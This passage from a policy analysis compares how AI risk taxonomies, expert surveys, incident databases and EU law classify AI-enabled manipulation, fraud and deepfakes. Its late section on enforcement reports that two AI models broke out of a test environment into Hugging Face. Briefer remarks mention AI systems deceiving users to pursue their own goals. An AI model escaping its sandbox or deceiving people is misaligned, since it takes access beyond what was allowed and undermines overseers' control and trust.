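| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Deliberate campaigns to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour | 6% | 51% |
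| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Deceiving or manipulating others for personal advantage, including humiliating or sexual imagery | 5% | 40% |

The repository has no subdomain for impersonation, so someone looking for "manipulation" in it has to know the motive first. The Del Mastro call goes under 4.3 because the caller wanted money, and the Wittman video goes under 4.1 because its maker apparently wanted to influence an election. Deception also appears in the domain for AI safety failures, where subdomain 7.1 covers systems that deceive people to pursue their own goals, and 7.2 includes persuasion and manipulation among dangerous capabilities.

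Only 3.2 is named for damage to something people share. Its rather narrow definition refers to highly personalised misinformation and "filter bubbles", in which people see only what matches their existing beliefs. Neither Rini's worry about recordings nor the liar's dividend involves either of these. A coder would probably still put both under 3.2, because the other three subdomains fit even worse.

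The percentages in the table measure how often a subject appears in earlier lists of risks. Slattery and colleagues coded the risks as the original documents presented them, without judging how likely or serious they were, so the one percent for polluted public information does not show that the danger is minor.

It is also unclear whether the subdomains exclude one another. Saeri and colleagues describe them in a supplement as designed to be mutually exclusive, but explain in a footnote that Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to the most relevant place. A test by Rao and colleagues supports the footnote. They had GPT-4o sort the repository's risks into the seven domains, and it agreed with the human coders 83 percent of the time. Many of the disagreements involved malicious use or misinformation, and on inspection they were not clearly errors. For example, one entry concerned AI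 content that spreads false information, discrimination and private data. The human coders put it under discrimination and toxicity, while the model put it under misinformation, and both choices are defensible. Giving each risk a single code prevents double counting, but it doesn't show that the risk is of only one kind.

### Thirteen categories of systemic risk

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) drew on academic writing for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which lists only systemic risks. They searched three databases for documents that combined a term for AI with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "societal harm" or "catastrophic risk". This produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112, and a closer check reduced these to 86. The team then drew up 13 categories of risk and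 50 sources of risk from a rapid review of the 86.

The categories in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Information manipulation is closest to "information", which means large-scale influence on communication and on how people come to know things, and "democracy", which means the erosion of democratic processes and of trust in institutions. Deception, impersonation and persuasion are not categories. The taxonomy lists the ability to persuade, the widespread use of persuasion tools and the difficulty of detecting synthetic content among the sources of risk. This separation is helpful because it treats manipulation as a possible cause and the damaged election or information system as the risk.

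Fraud is absent from the 13 categories, but that is weak evidence that fraud cannot be systemic, because a paper on voice-cloning scams would have entered the review only if it also used one of the search phrases. Uuk and colleagues started from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and used the Act's own examples to organise their findings, so their list doesn't independently support the Act. They describe the list as a first version and take no position on how plausible any of the risks are. A danger's inclusion shows that academics have discussed it as large in scale, but it doesn't establish that a particular deepfake reaches that scale.

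### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies information manipulation in the way most likely to mislead. The report carries unusual authority because its advisory panel included experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its risk chapter has three parts: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Influence and manipulation" is in the part on malicious use, next to "AI-generated content and criminal activity", which covers scams, blackmail, defamation and sexual deepfakes. The part on systemic risks has only two sections, on labour markets and on human autonomy.

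In their section on manipulation, Bengio and colleagues describe harms that range from the exploitation of individuals to the erosion of public trust in information systems, which they place "at a systemic level". The table of contents alone could suggest that the international panel considers manipulation non-systemic, but they write that their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and that a risk may cut across several of them.

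The boundaries are loose elsewhere too. The section on manipulation mainly concerns misuse, but it also discusses companion apps optimised for engagement, which may unintentionally foster dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. The section on criminal content focuses on harm to individuals, but it also mentions the concern that deepfakes could make court evidence less reliable, which would affect everyone who depends on the courts.

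Much of the difficulty comes from the word "systemic". Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. They note in a footnote that the AI Act uses the term differently, for risks of large-scale harm. Their definition is based on where a risk comes from, while the Act's depends more on the size of the harm. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a disinformation campaign and still disagree on whether to call it systemic if they used different definitions.

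The first edition, from January 2025, also put manipulation under malicious use, but its headings separated private from public harm. One section was called "Harm to individuals through fake content" and the next "Manipulation of public opinion". The 2026 headings name activities instead. The systemic part also covers less than it did in 2025, when it covered labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the 2026 edition to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they name the environment, privacy and copyright among the subjects they left out. The absence of those subjects therefore doesn't show that anyone had reclassified them.

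The systemic part has a new section on human autonomy, which comes closest to covering manipulation that nobody intends. It deals with people who rely on AI so heavily that they think less critically or trust its output without checking. A chatbot that gradually shapes its users' beliefs without anyone planning it could arguably fall under either section.

The table shows where four cases would go in each taxonomy. Some of the placements are judgements, because few compilers discuss these exact cases.

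| Taxonomy | Cloned voice used for a scam | Deepfake used to sway an election | Chatbot gives a wrong polling date | General loss of trust in information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Malicious uses | Malicious uses | Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms |
| NIST profile | No clear heading | Information integrity | Confabulation | Information integrity |
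| Slattery and colleagues | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Uuk and colleagues | No category | Democracy or information, if large in scale | Inaccuracy is a source of risk | Information or democracy |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use: criminal activity | Malicious use: influence and manipulation | Malfunctions: reliability | Malicious use, as an effect "at a systemic level" |

### Whether misuse and systemic risk exclude each other

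People sometimes argue that a harm must be either systemic or misuse, not both. They reason that systemic risks arise from a whole society's ordinary use of AI, whereas misuse has a culprit. Because a disinformation campaign has a culprit, they would count it as misuse.

The conclusion fails if "systemic" refers to the extent of the harm, because a culprit can do large-scale damage. Uuk and colleagues list terrorist access to AI as a source of systemic risk, and they quote a passage from the AI Act's preamble that includes conditions of misuse among the influences on systemic risk. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

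The argument looks stronger under the narrower definition that Bengio and colleagues use, since a single attacker is not "widespread deployment". But misuse can also be widespread. If ten thousand people each fake one recording, whether to win a custody dispute, embarrass a rival or get an insurance payout, they are all misusing AI. None of them wants the public to stop believing recordings, and no single fake would cause that. If the public does stop, it will be because the tools are widespread, so the harm is systemic even under this definition, even though misuse caused it.

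A case can involve misuse, systemic harm, both or neither. The Del Mastro call is misuse without systemic harm. A campaign of fake accounts that spoiled an election would be both. A chatbot's mistake that causes one voter to miss an election is neither. A widely used model with an unplanned slant could cause systemic harm without misuse.

Still, the category of misuse is worth keeping because it helps identify who can act. Police can look for a caller who cloned a voice, and a developer can close the account of someone running fake profiles. Neither remedy addresses a model whose slant nobody chose. A careful classification should therefore record the cause and the extent of a harm separately. The headings in the 2026 report give only the cause, so they leave open whether the harm is systemic.

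### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The taxonomies described so far contain little information about which risks are serious. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge how serious the risks are in each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

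Participants rated only the subdomains in which they reported expertise, which 71 did for false information, 93 for fraud and 96 for disinformation. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that existing practices would continue, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

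If existing practices continue, false or misleading information ranks fifth in severity, with a mean of 3.44. The top three risks all score 3.49: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.05 is too small to matter much. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from false information at 12.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 8.9 to 18.1).

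Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent. Disinformation and influence came third at 22.1 percent, and loss of consensus reality tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6 percent. Fraud and scams were not in the top five on either measure.

The ranking of concerns suggests that experts consider damage to public information worse than fraud. The severity ranking is harder to interpret, because the subdomain that came fifth covers inadvertent falsehoods, and its definition refers to physical, emotional and material harm to people who act on false beliefs. Participants also sometimes confused the subdomains. One explained a severity rating for false information by citing scams that cost Australians about $10 billion a year, which belong under fraud.

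A harm can score as highly severe without being systemic. Harm could count as catastrophic on the panel's scale if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion or left a society unable to discern facts. Private losses alone could reach $100 billion, and they would still be a collective harm in Smuha's sense. The scale also has a gap between $10 billion, where the level below catastrophic ends, and $100 billion, so the $68 billion in American scam losses that Arshad cites would fit neither level.

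There are also reasons to treat the probabilities with caution. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. About 79 percent of participants came from Europe or North America. The study is good evidence of what concerns this group but weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

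### What incident records count

Fraud is much more prominent in records of past harm. The AI Incident Database collects cases, mostly from news reports, in which AI caused harm or failed. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the 869 incidents it held in January 2025. The subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 percent of incidents, while the one for disinformation, surveillance and influence made up 7 percent. Misinformation accounted for another 13 percent. Not all of the 15 percent involved money, since the fraud subdomain also covers sexual imagery.

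Li and Bickersteth took 499 incidents involving generative AI from the same database and a similar one, and classified the harms in more detail. An incident could have more than one harm.

| Harm | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 |
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 |
| Spreading misconceptions or false beliefs | 68 |
| Loss of money or earnings | 52 |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 10 |
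| Erosion of trust in public information | 6 |
| Loss of trust in institutions | 4 |

These figures only partly support the common view that AI mostly takes money from individuals and rarely harms society. Lost money appears about five times as often as polluted information and almost nine times as often as eroded trust, but political manipulation appears nearly twice as often as lost money. Not all the money came from individuals, either. In one of the 499 cases, two men in China used deepfake videos to get past a tax authority's face-recognition check and defrauded it of 500 million yuan, or about $76 million.

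The high count for political manipulation, 95 cases, is better evidence that people try to manipulate elections than that they succeed. A database can include a fake video of a candidate as soon as a newspaper reports it, even if nobody has checked whether it changed any votes. By contrast, a report that someone lost money to a scam already documents the harm.

Damage to society could also be missing from these records because an incident needs a date and an event that a journalist can describe. The call to Del Mastro qualifies, but a slow decline in people's trust in recordings does not. Rao and colleagues similarly say that systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so newspapers are less likely to report them. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18 percent of the risks that researchers describe but only 4 percent of recorded incidents.

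A taxonomy's categories also depend on who reports the harms. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Some of the broadest concerns in the MIT repository, such as the concentration of power, came up too rarely to form a category. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to Reddit's focus on individual, everyday experience. They did include a category for political disinformation. They placed impersonation under financial harm and deepfakes under misleading content, and most of the deepfake posts were about sexual images made without the consent of the person depicted.

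Selective reporting also hides harm to individuals. Bengio and colleagues point out that people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment, so the databases probably undercount scams. The low counts for polluted information, meanwhile, may mean that little damage has occurred. Incident records can't distinguish unreported damage from an absence of damage. That would require measuring a whole population over time, for example with repeated surveys of whom people trust and how well they can identify what is real.

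## Applying the tests in European law

Two European laws impose duties related to "systemic risk". The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, starts from how many people use a service, while the AI Act starts from how capable a model is. The same disinformation campaign can therefore count as a systemic risk under one law but not the other. Neither test matches Smuha's distinction between individual and societal harm, so the tests determine what a company has to do but don't settle whether information manipulation is a systemic harm in the wider sense.

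### Reach under the Digital Services Act

The DSA places its strictest duties on very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which are services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Smaller services have no duty to assess systemic risk. A forum with one million users would be exempt even if it were the main source of a false rumour that decided a referendum in Slovenia.

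The DSA doesn't define systemic risk. As Hacker and colleagues explain, Article 34 instead lists four categories that services above the threshold must assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

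Information manipulation fits most obviously under civic discourse and elections. Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so nobody has to show that a campaign changed any votes. It also requires services to consider whether fake accounts or automated use make a risk worse. If a thousand accounts like IntelEye's argued about a Dutch election on a very large platform, the platform would have to include such campaigns in its risk assessment. IntelEye's own accounts addressed Israelis, so they probably fall outside the article, which concerns risks in the EU.

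Fraud can also count as a systemic risk under the DSA, as illegal content. The DSA's preamble extends that category to illegal activities, but only if they involve dissemination or amplification. Thousands of adverts in which a cloned finance minister recommends a fake investment would meet that condition, even though each loss falls on an individual. The call to Deborah Del Mastro would not, because no platform spread it. A harm can therefore be a systemic risk under the DSA but only a collective harm in Smuha's sense.

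The category for elections is probably the hardest to apply. Hacker and colleagues note that the preamble gives little detailed guidance on it, and they attribute this to disagreement among member states about how platforms should handle political speech. A platform can use criminal law to judge whether an advert is fraudulent, but it has no comparable text for judging when a debate has become worse.

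### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

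It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since many conversations never involve a web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a user asking about a local election. If the user asks for the candidates' names, the answer should fall under the DSA. If the user then discusses whom to vote for, that conversation may not, although it could easily include misinformation. Stan adds that the alternative label, "platform", would have raised a different difficulty, because platform law shields companies from liability for what their users upload, and a chatbot's answers are not really someone else's content.

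Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way to include the conversations, because Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems", and the chat function could be one of those. Their argument is plausible, since users type both kinds of question into the same box and the same company's models answer both. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its messaging, which suggests it may treat parts of one app differently.

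Even on the narrower view, OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. Outside researchers will also gain a right to request data to study systemic risks. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Such data could fill some of the gaps in incident databases.

### The elements of the AI Act's definition

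The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65). For a risk to qualify:

1. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact must come either from the models' reach or from negative effects, which may have happened already or be reasonable to expect. The effects can be on fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole.
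4. It must be able to propagate at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and the customers they serve.

This test applies to a risk that a model creates, whereas most people who classify a harm start from an event. Strictly speaking, we can use the article only to decide whether a model carries a systemic risk, not whether the Del Mastro call or the IntelEye campaign was itself systemic. Those events are evidence about the risk carried by the models that make them possible.

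Negative effects are the easiest element to show for manipulation. Interference in an election affects both society as a whole and the right to vote, and these effects only have to be reasonably foreseeable. The Act's wording offers reach as an alternative to negative effects, but reach alone can't be sufficient, because a risk under the Act requires some probability of harm.

Propagation is also fairly easy to show, provided one looks for the kind each law covers. Hacker and colleagues contrast "horizontal" spread from user to user, which concerns the DSA, with "vertical" spread from a model into the services built on it, which concerns the AI Act. The deepfake of Rob Wittman spread horizontally when people shared it. If hundreds of companies build on a model that can write persuasive messages for any buyer, that capability spreads vertically, even if no message goes viral.

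The Act describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also meet the definition in Article 3(65) to count as systemically risky, although Article 51, which sets out these rules, could be read as requiring only advanced capabilities. They reason that a very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk.

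### What "specific" means

Whether the definition covers manipulation depends mostly on the word "specific". People could run disinformation campaigns with older models, and without any AI before that, so it isn't obvious how the risk is specific to the newest models. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings.

| What has to be specific | Test | Result for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| The category of risk | Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk | Out, because older models pose it too |
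| The level of risk | The most advanced models pose a significantly higher risk than others | In, if they make manipulation significantly more likely or more severe |
| The capability behind the risk | The most advanced models have the capability, even if others share it | In, because they can all produce text |

If the law required a new category of risk, it would cover hardly anything, because older models can also give some help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Requiring only that the most advanced models have the capability would make the test too broad, since writing text would then count as a high-impact capability. The Commission rejects that view in its guidelines on general-purpose models, and the Act's reliance on benchmarks and computing power would make little sense under it.

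Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the comparison of risk levels is the best account of the current law. It fits the Act's definition of risk as a matter of degree, and the preamble's statement that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities.

Suppose an older model changes the vote of two in every hundred people who talk to it about an election, while the newest model changes six. That increase would probably be large enough for manipulation to qualify. If the figures were 5.8 and 6, it would not, even though the newest model would be just as persuasive. The legal question therefore depends on experiments that compare models rather than on measurements of how harmful manipulation is overall.

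As a result, an older model may lose its status as a systemic risk when a better one appears, even though nothing about its use has changed. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target. For manipulation, the comparison could also fail if cheap models became as persuasive as the best ones. The danger to elections would then be greater, but no longer specific to the most advanced models.

Voice-cloning scams are a weak case for systemic risk under this test, because small specialised speech models can already imitate a victim's daughter in distress. An advanced model might add greatly to the risk if it could hold thousands of such conversations at once and adapt to each victim, but a provider or regulator would have to show that it does.

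### An impact on the market

The condition about the EU market can be read in two ways, with opposite results for fraud and election interference. If "market" means economic interests, mass fraud easily meets the condition, because it takes money from consumers and raises costs for banks. A fake video that decides a presidential election might not meet it, since the video need not affect prices. That would be strange, because the definition refers to society as a whole.

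The condition probably comes from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. But Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA has the same legal basis and no such condition. They prefer a broader interpretation, in which the EU market is a legal order partly made up of fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights is also damage to the market. The definition links market impact to effects on rights, and the Act lists the protection of rights among its aims. They concede that the definition's wording isn't conclusive, because it still seems to require a separate impact on the market.

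The Code of Practice supports the broader interpretation, since it treats a risk to democratic processes as systemic without requiring the harm to be measured in money. A court could still reject that interpretation, because a voluntary code cannot change the Act. On either interpretation, the impact must occur in the EU, so a model that distorted only Israeli elections would not meet the condition.

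### Manipulation in the drafts of the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turns the definition into instructions for model providers. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Manipulation was in all three drafts published before the final text, but its description changed considerably.

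| Version | Name of the risk | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale manipulation, disinformation and misinformation, with examples such as election interference and loss of trust in the media |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Scale and harm become part of the name |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Harmful manipulation | People make decisions that they would not otherwise have made, which causes significant harm on a large scale; examples include large-scale fraud |
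| Final text, July 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

The first draft was the broadest. It explicitly named damage to society, and it covered unintended falsehoods by including misinformation. One example was that knowledge might become more uniform or oversimplified, which could happen through ordinary use of a popular chatbot.

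The third draft focused on the individual. It took its central test, whether a person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, from the Act's ban on manipulative AI systems, and added a requirement of scale. Under that wording, a very large number of private losses could amount to systemic risk, as the draft's mention of fraud confirmed.

The drafters removed the example of fraud from the final text, and the test now depends on who is targeted. They may no longer have considered fraud systemic, or they may have thought the new wording covered the worst cases anyway, but the deletion is weak evidence for either explanation.

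### The final definition, phrase by phrase

The definition covers risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The word "enabling" means that a model can pose the risk even if a political consultancy does the manipulating. "Strategic" implies a plan, which excludes a chatbot that mistakenly gives a voter last year's polling date. It probably also excludes a slant that nobody chose, although the definition doesn't specify whose plan counts. "Strategic" could therefore also cover a model that misled its users to pursue its own goal.

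The definition lists persuasion as one of the means, along with deception and personalised targeting, so the word "distortion" has to separate manipulation from honest argument. A chatbot that persuades millions of people to get vaccinated by giving them accurate evidence isn't distorting their beliefs. The definition also covers "behaviour or beliefs", which is broader than the third draft's focus on decisions. A campaign that convinced half a country that its election was rigged would now count even if nobody acted on that belief.

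The most important words in the definition are "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Either target is enough to qualify. The definition doesn't say how many people make a population large. An attempt to manipulate all the voters in Malta would surely meet the definition, even though they number less than one percent of the DSA's threshold, while a campaign about the mayor of one small town probably would not. Since the population only has to be the target, the risk exists even if most people would ignore the messages.

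Scams are difficult to classify. A gang that calls ten thousand parents using cloned voices deals with them one at a time, and each parent makes a separate decision about their own money. The parents could be treated as a large population or as many separate individuals. The third draft would have settled this by naming fraud. The final text is unclear, but the better reading is probably that fraud qualifies only where an AI system runs it as a single coordinated operation across a population.

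The reference to high-stakes decision-makers means that a single victim can be enough. A minister or a general clearly qualifies, and an election official who can close a city's polling stations probably does too. The criterion is presumably how much the decision affects other people. Del Mastro's decision was terrible for her, but its effects hardly went beyond her family. A company's finance director who sends €20 million to a fraudster comes closer to qualifying. The sum is large, but unless the company is something like a major bank or a power grid operator, its owners bear most of the loss.

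The definition then uses the word "particularly" to introduce conversations with several exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. These are typical cases rather than conditions, so a single fake comment can still be part of the risk. The emphasis on conversation matters because the DSA designation may not cover that part of ChatGPT.

The name of the risk includes the word "harmful", but its definition no longer requires significant harm, as the third draft did. It only adds that the capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Taken literally, the definition might cover an AI campaign that misled millions of shoppers about toothpaste. In case of doubt, the Code's preamble directs readers to the probability and severity of harm and to Article 3(65), which together should exclude the toothpaste campaign.

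### Essential and contributing characteristics

An appendix to the Code also lists characteristics that help providers decide whether a risk is systemic. Three are essential and come from the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can propagate at scale across the value chain. Six contributing characteristics are not required but make a systemic classification more likely.

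The table applies the contributing characteristics to two kinds of manipulation. The assessments are judgements, and better evidence could change several of them.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Covert election campaign | Voice-cloning scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with a model's capabilities | Probably, if better models persuade better | Weakly, because simple tools are enough |
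| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with a model's reach | Yes | Yes |
| High velocity | Harm can outpace the response | Yes, in the last days before a vote | Yes, within one phone call |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can set off others | Possibly, through unrest or loss of trust | Only if people stop trusting calls or banks |
| Difficult to reverse | Repair takes extraordinary effort or is impossible | Yes, once a result stands | Often for the victim, rarely for the system |
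| Asymmetric impact | A few actors can do disproportionate damage | Yes | Partly, where software makes the calls |

The scams meet several of the contributing characteristics, but these alone do little to show that a harm is systemic, because speed and reach are common to many private harms. The essential characteristics give a stronger reason to exclude the scams, mainly because it is doubtful that the risk is specific to advanced models.

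Measure 2.1 of the Code requires a provider that signs it to identify systemic risks by compiling its own list of possible risks and analysing their characteristics. The provider must also include four specified risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory therefore can't leave out harmful manipulation by arguing that it lacks one of the listed characteristics, but it may still conclude, after testing, that the risk from its model is acceptable.

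The characteristics matter more for kinds of manipulation that the definition doesn't cover. A provider could add mass fraud, unintended falsehoods and a general loss of trust in recordings to its own list of risks, since it has to consider risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole. But Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will achieve much, because the Code concentrates on the four specified risks. That focus gives providers less reason to search hard for others.

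### Rules that protect particular people

The Act still covers much of the manipulation that it doesn't treat as systemic. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are all met. The technique must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

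The ban has no threshold for computing power, users or victims, so a crude system that deceives one person can breach it. It has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law. The ban also has requirements that the Code does not, including that the deceived person make a decision. It would not apply if someone came to believe a false story about a candidate but did nothing about it, whereas the Code also covers distorted beliefs.

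Suppose the kidnapping call had gone to a mother in Lyon. In a panic that left her little chance to think, she would have sent money she would otherwise have kept, and the loss would be significant. It is uncertain whether the AI system used the deceptive technique. If it only produced the crying voice, one could argue that the caller did the deceiving. An AI agent that made the call and invented the threats itself would fit the ban much better. French criminal law would treat the call as fraud in either case.

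Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and to mark synthetic text, sound, images and video in a form that machines can detect. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial, and a similar duty applies to some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for providers that fail to mark output at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

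A kidnapper will not disclose that the daughter's voice is fake. Marking by the provider may be more useful because it doesn't depend on the caller's honesty, though a mother on the telephone can't detect a machine-readable mark. The duties also protect more than individual viewers, since the Act's preamble justifies marking partly by the effect of synthetic content on trust in the information ecosystem. So we can't tell from an Article 50 duty whether a harm is individual or societal.

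### Which duties follow

The four sets of rules can apply to the same conduct, so a finding under one of them doesn't rule out the others.

| Finding | Who has duties | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned manipulation (AI Act, Article 5) | Those who supply or use the system | Not to supply or use it | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Artificial content or conversation (AI Act, Article 50) | Providers and users of AI systems, depending on the duty | Inform people, mark content, disclose deepfakes | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
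| Model with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) | The model's provider | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Systemic risk of a very large service (DSA, Articles 34 and 35) | The platform or search engine | Assess and reduce risks, undergo audits, give researchers data | 6% of turnover |

A provider that follows the Code meets its duties on systemic risk through a fixed procedure. It adopts a safety framework, writes scenarios for how each risk could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates the risk. If the result is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. The provider must complete this procedure at least once before the model goes on the market, and must continue to monitor the model afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office,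 the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, told signatories in July 2026 that analysing how people use a model can form part of this monitoring. That could be valuable for manipulation, since a laboratory test may show how persuasive a model is but not whether anyone is using it to run a campaign.

Sources disagree about what a provider gains by signing the Code. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that codes of practice do not create a presumption of compliance with the Act, while Hacker and colleagues write that complying with the Code does. The lawmakers' account should carry more weight, and it agrees with the Code, which describes adherence as less than conclusive evidence. Providers may still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

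### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It mostly postponed rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and its preamble mentions no change to the definition of systemic risk. It also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December. The preamble calls such images sexual violence against individuals and also describes abuse at scale. Lawmakers can therefore ban a system that causes both individual and wider harm without first deciding whether it poses a systemic risk.

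The Omnibus also makes the DSA's assessment, mitigation and audit duties the "first point of entry" when AI is part of a very large service, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. An assessor of ChatGPT's search function should therefore look first at the DSA's categories. This order could leave a gap if the assessments under the two laws stay separate. Hacker and colleagues argue that a platform's reach can turn a model's errors into a problem for society, so an assessment has to consider the model and the platform together.

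The AI Office gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report, that the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

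These powers are too new for anyone to know how the AI Office will interpret "large populations" or "specific". The office can also use them only if it finds out what has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A covert influence campaign could easily go unnoticed for longer than a break-in at a well-known company. Enforcement within member states is slower still. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance, according to a parliamentary briefing that Gao cites.

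### The dispute over a narrow definition

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the older DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They mainly object that the AI Act confuses whether a risk is systemic with which companies should have to manage it. An image model far behind the most advanced models can produce sexual images of real people in great numbers, and outdated AI in banks can cause repeated failures. It is hard to see why the existence of a more advanced model elsewhere would make either risk less systemic. They also criticise the Code for leaving large-scale discrimination and false information out of its specified risks. Harmful manipulation is the only one of the Code's four specified risks that refers to fundamental rights, and it does so only to a limited extent.

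Hacker and colleagues acknowledge three good reasons for keeping the duties narrow: small companies avoid a disproportionate burden, providers can tell from a clear threshold whether the duties apply to them, and regulators can concentrate on the most likely sources of danger. During the negotiations over the Code, there was also concern that a wider range of risks would make providers' costs harder to predict.

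Manipulation suggests a further reason to base the test on the increase in risk. Anyone who has downloaded an older model can keep using it to write propaganda, and no duty on the developer of a new model will change that. The developer can control only how much its own model adds to the risk. A test based on that increase directs the developer's effort there, without making it answer for every lie that people could have told without its help.

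These reasons justify limiting who has duties, but they don't show that less advanced models pose no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk by its effects, and then state separately which models fall under Article 55, using thresholds such as computing power, benchmark results or company size. This seems better, because it would keep the practical advantages of a narrow scope without implying that only advanced models pose systemic risk. Until the law changes, an assessor can record separately whether a harm is systemic and whether Article 55 applies. If thousands of fake accounts running on an old, freely available model spoiled a national election, the harm would be systemic by the four criteria, although Article 55 would impose no duty on the model's developer.

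## Applying AI developers' thresholds for severe harm

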